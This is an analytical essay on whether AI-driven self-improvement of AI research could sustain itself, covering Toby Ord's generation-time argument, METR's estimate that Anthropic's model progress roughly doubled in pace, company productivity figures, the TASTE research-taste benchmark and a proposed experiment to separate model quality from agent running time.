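When r is above 1, the standard equation predicts infinite progress by a finite date. Nobody expects this, but the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a problem that would arise long before then. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a company has to design, train and deploy a system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

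He proves that progress can't become infinite by a finite date unless generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed would settle into exponential growth of 16-fold a year and would not become infinite by any finite date.

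Ord expects a minimum of this kind. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but he thinks their gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved, and training a new model can take three months or more. He therefore thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaces people, continue at a high but steady rate, and eventually level off. An r above 1 for a few years would be limited evidence of what comes next, because the outcome depends on the whole process.

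If generation times can't fall below a minimum, how much each generation adds becomes more important. Suppose a company completes four generations a year, each adds one SD of research ability, and ideas don't get harder to find. Over the year, research would become about 5 times as productive if each SD multiplies output by 1.5, and 16 times as productive if each SD doubles it. With a factor of 3.6 per SD, which is implied by Polish scientists' paper counts, research would become about 168 times as productive.

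### How steep the returns must be

A rough calculation combines these limits with the evidence on people. For progress to keep accelerating, each tenfold improvement in software must multiply research effort by more than 10 to the power 1/r, which is 6.8 if r is 1.2. Under Greenblatt's preferred version of his rule, a tenfold gain in effective compute gives a company 3.75 times as much AI labour and makes each copy about 1.2 SDs better. The improvement in each copy has to supply the rest of the required increase in research effort.

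The table shows how much each SD of ability would have to multiply research effort. In the middle column, experiments are scarce enough that quadrupling labour only doubles output. In the last column, they are so scarce that extra labour adds nothing, and the only gain comes from choosing and interpreting experiments better.

| r | Extra labour counts in full | Extra labour counts as its square root | Extra labour adds nothing |
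|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (an estimate from computer chess) | 3.4 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 (an estimate from language models) | none needed | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 (AI 2027) | none needed | none needed | 1.6 |

The surveys of AI researchers suggest a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 per SD of taste, and the wider studies of patents suggest about 2. With factors in this range, the loop could sustain itself if r is 1.9 and extra labour still helps somewhat. If r is 1.2, a factor of 1.6 would be borderline even if labour counted in full. If scarce experiments made extra labour useless, the loop would need a factor of about 5 to sustain itself. That is higher than the 3.6 from paper counts, which includes the effects of money, reputation and luck.

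The calculation assumes that every tenfold gain adds 1.2 SDs of ability, however capable the AI already is, and that the value of an SD stays constant. If the returns to ability plateaued, further SDs would not increase research effort, and the loop could sustain itself only where the table shows that no such increase is needed.

Greater ability can speed up research a great deal without sustaining the self-improvement loop. If each SD of ability multiplies what a researcher gets from an experiment by 1.5, an AI six SDs above the best researcher would get about 11 times as much from each experiment on the same chips. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year.

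## Speed-ups measured at AI companies

During 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much their own systems speed up their research. The most careful estimate came from METR, an outside group whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

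### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Anthropic keeps its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

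On the recent trend the score rises about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15. The figure of 29 comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post with redrawn versions of METR's graph. dprkay suspects that part of the rise was a one-off jump when Anthropic moved to Mythos, a larger family of models. After allowing for the jump, the recent slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still inside METR's interval. However, a jump from a larger model family may not happen again next year.

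When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. Salvaggio objects that developers now train models directly on such tasks, rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, so the models improve most at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. On this view, a doubled pace on the index doesn't imply a doubled pace at everything a company needs to build a better model. The index could also understate progress, because many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum score and can no longer register much improvement. METR's staff have the same trouble with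 their own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills AI research needs are becoming harder to measure.

### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but says this is substantially uncertain. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

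These figures give a rough value for the AI progress multiplier used in the AI 2027 forecast, a measure that counts only software progress. Suppose that before October 2025 half of progress came from growing computing power and half from better software, and that computing power has kept growing at its old rate. For the overall pace to double, software must improve three times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, software would have improved 1.4 times as fast as before without AI. The multiplier is 3 divided by 1.4, or about 2.1. METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the overall pace give multipliers of about 1.4 and 2.8.

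AI 2027 places its first milestone, the superhuman coder, in March 2027 and assigns it a multiplier of 5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

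METR's comparison can't show whether the speed-up compounds, because it covers only two periods and so gives one change of slope. A company whose pace doubled once and then held steady would produce the same result as one in the first year of a runaway process. METR found no bottleneck, such as computing power or data, that would stop the pace from rising further, but it understood that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

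### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the benchmark slopes but must rely on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

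The redactions matter partly because Anthropic's earlier public statement suggested a smaller speed-up. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

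Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company has reached a factor of 2. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

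### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that this share was about 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and grouped them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI shared each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. To "lead" roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any category, but it at least collaborated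 on more than 90 per cent of the work.

Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, though people's assessments of their own AI use have problems too. The timing matters more, because the index began to rise faster in October 2025, months before Claude led even 1 per cent of the work. AI-led work therefore can't explain the start of the acceleration. Ordinary AI assistance might, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

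The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. For illustration, if output grew with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models and found that all of them put the gain in a researcher's effective output above twofold, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with him.

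Estimates based on staff opinion are higher. Anthropic has reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be just as well off with no AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The essay considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it gave little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

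OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

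Suppose each task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If failed attempts take no extra time, handing over a training-run check saves an average of 1.9 hours. Handing over the complex code saves an average of only a quarter of an hour, which makes using an agent barely worthwhile.

The 46 per cent also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rate would understate the improvement. The rate would also rise without any change in the agents if researchers learned which tasks the agents can manage.

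Earlier, in September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures running time, not whether the experiments succeed, so it is not a threefold speed-up in research.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
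|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (METR's estimate) | Pace about doubled | Growth of a benchmark index |
| Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Who does the work, in Claude's judgement |
| Anthropic | 8 times as much merged code | Quantity of code |
| OpenAI | 46% of delegated tasks finished unaided | Success on tasks that staff chose to hand over |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Running time |

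Only the first row concerns the pace of progress itself, and outsiders don't know exactly what its index contains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the index has more programming and agent tasks and fewer advanced mathematics tasks than the Epoch AI original.

### Does research taste lag behind?

The tasks that OpenAI's agents do well have clear goals, unlike choosing what to work on. On TASTE, Anthropic's test with 92 pairs of safety research proposals, the best model scored 60 per cent and people an estimated 77. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes how much effort it took to get people to agree even that often.

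Claude wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, agreement was an estimated 53 per cent, barely above chance. Keeping only the revised scores in which researchers felt strongly confident raised it to 68 per cent, and then keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it to 77 per cent. The 92 pairs are therefore the ones on which people agree most. People would probably do worse on randomly chosen pairs, which would narrow the gap between them and AI.

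The test is also small, with only 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model's 60 per cent is only about two standard errors above chance and more than three below the human figure. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The sample is too small to rank the models against each other, but skill at agent tasks has apparently not led to skill at this one.

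Some evidence suggests that the weakness is narrower than poor taste in general. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, the best model scored 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Better training might fix that.

Salvaggio describes an experiment closer to real research. The experimenters gave AI agents research questions from papers that scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, then asked those scientists to grade the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they failed at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon a hopeless approach and start again.

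However, in the preliminary TasteVal result mentioned earlier, Opus 5 matched human experts despite scoring near chance on TASTE. TasteVal problems have a score that anyone can check, and an agent can correct a bad choice after seeing the result. In TASTE, the model judges once and nobody runs the experiment. I think this difference explains more of the gap between the two results than any general lag in judgement, and it suggests that AI taste is already good where results arrive quickly and poor where they don't.

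TASTE counts agreement with researchers as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong. Such a test can show that AI is catching up with researchers, but it can't measure how far AI has surpassed them.

### Slow relative to what?

In September, Ramez Naam argued that AI's gains are slow relative to the growth in companies' inputs. Inputs have indeed grown fast. Patel reports that agent use by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Compared with that sevenfold rise in spending, a doubling of pace over a year looks like a poor return.

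The objection is that whether progress looks slow depends on how it is measured. Suppose a company's inputs grow fourfold each year and its score on a capability index rises by 15 points each year. Plotted against inputs, the score flattens badly, because each 15-point gain takes four times the inputs of the last. But a benchmark score has no natural unit. The same models could instead be measured by METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days and so grows about sevenfold a year. By that measure, output grows faster than inputs.

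We can't tell from either graph whether the loop can sustain itself. That depends on the returns to research effort, which would require plotting software efficiency against research effort. The graphs use benchmark points and dollars as stand-ins. Heavy growth in inputs isn't in itself a bad sign for the loop, since the returns to research on computer chips were well above 1 even though progress required ever more researchers.

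### Smarter AI, or more of it

Even if METR's numbers are right and AI help has roughly doubled the pace of software progress at Anthropic, we can't infer the returns to intelligence from that speed-up, because several things changed at once. The models became more capable, companies ran far more of them, a given level of performance became cheaper, and researchers learned how to use them.

More labour of ordinary quality could explain the whole effect. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days per human workday, which brings the total to 4.1 days of labour for each human day. If an hour of agent work were as productive as an hour of human work, and progress grew with the square root of labour, as it might when experiments are scarce, progress would be 2.0 times as fast. That is close to the 2.1 calculated above for Anthropic. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different companies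 and an agent's hour probably isn't as productive as a person's. But because many more average workers could explain the figures this well, the figures aren't evidence for steep returns to smarter workers. They fit equally well if better models caused the whole speed-up and the extra running time added nothing.

Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which makes AI cheaper, from capability, which lets it do more tasks, but the companies' figures also mix these two. Two METR economists make a related point in a note about a paper they co-wrote on the feedback loop (METR, 2026). They list how much a rise in models' capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

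An experiment could separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of more agent running time. A company would randomly split its researchers into four groups, one for each combination of model (last year's or this year's) and agent running time (the old amount or four times as much). All four groups would have the same chips for experiments. The results might look like these invented ones.

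| | Old amount of running time | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| This year's model | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Here the better model makes research 1.6 times as fast, and the extra running time makes it 1.5 times as fast. Today a company sees only the 1.0 in the top left and the 2.4 in the bottom right, so it has to guess how much of the gain came from each. The experiment must hold running time fixed rather than spending, because the same money would buy more running time on a cheaper model.

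Comparing researchers' output with a better and a worse model would take a large experiment. If their output varied as much as Polish scientists' paper counts do, reliably detecting a 1.5-fold difference between two groups would take about 160 people in each. Having the same people switch between models every few weeks would take far fewer, though research often takes longer than that to produce results. The company would also have to keep some of its staff on the worse model while competing with other companies, which may be why nobody has published results from such an experiment.

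Even then, the 1.6 would be the gain from one generation of models. To convert it to a return per SD, someone would have to measure how many SDs of ability separate the two models, using tests that don't count research output. If the gap were 1.5 SDs, the factor per SD would be about 1.4.

Less ambitious data would help too. The METR economists think companies could release many more facts about AI's effect on research, and their paper lists the ones they want. Estimates of algorithmic progress inside a company would show how fast software is improving, without having to infer it from benchmark scores. METR's team saw such estimates at Anthropic but could not publish them.
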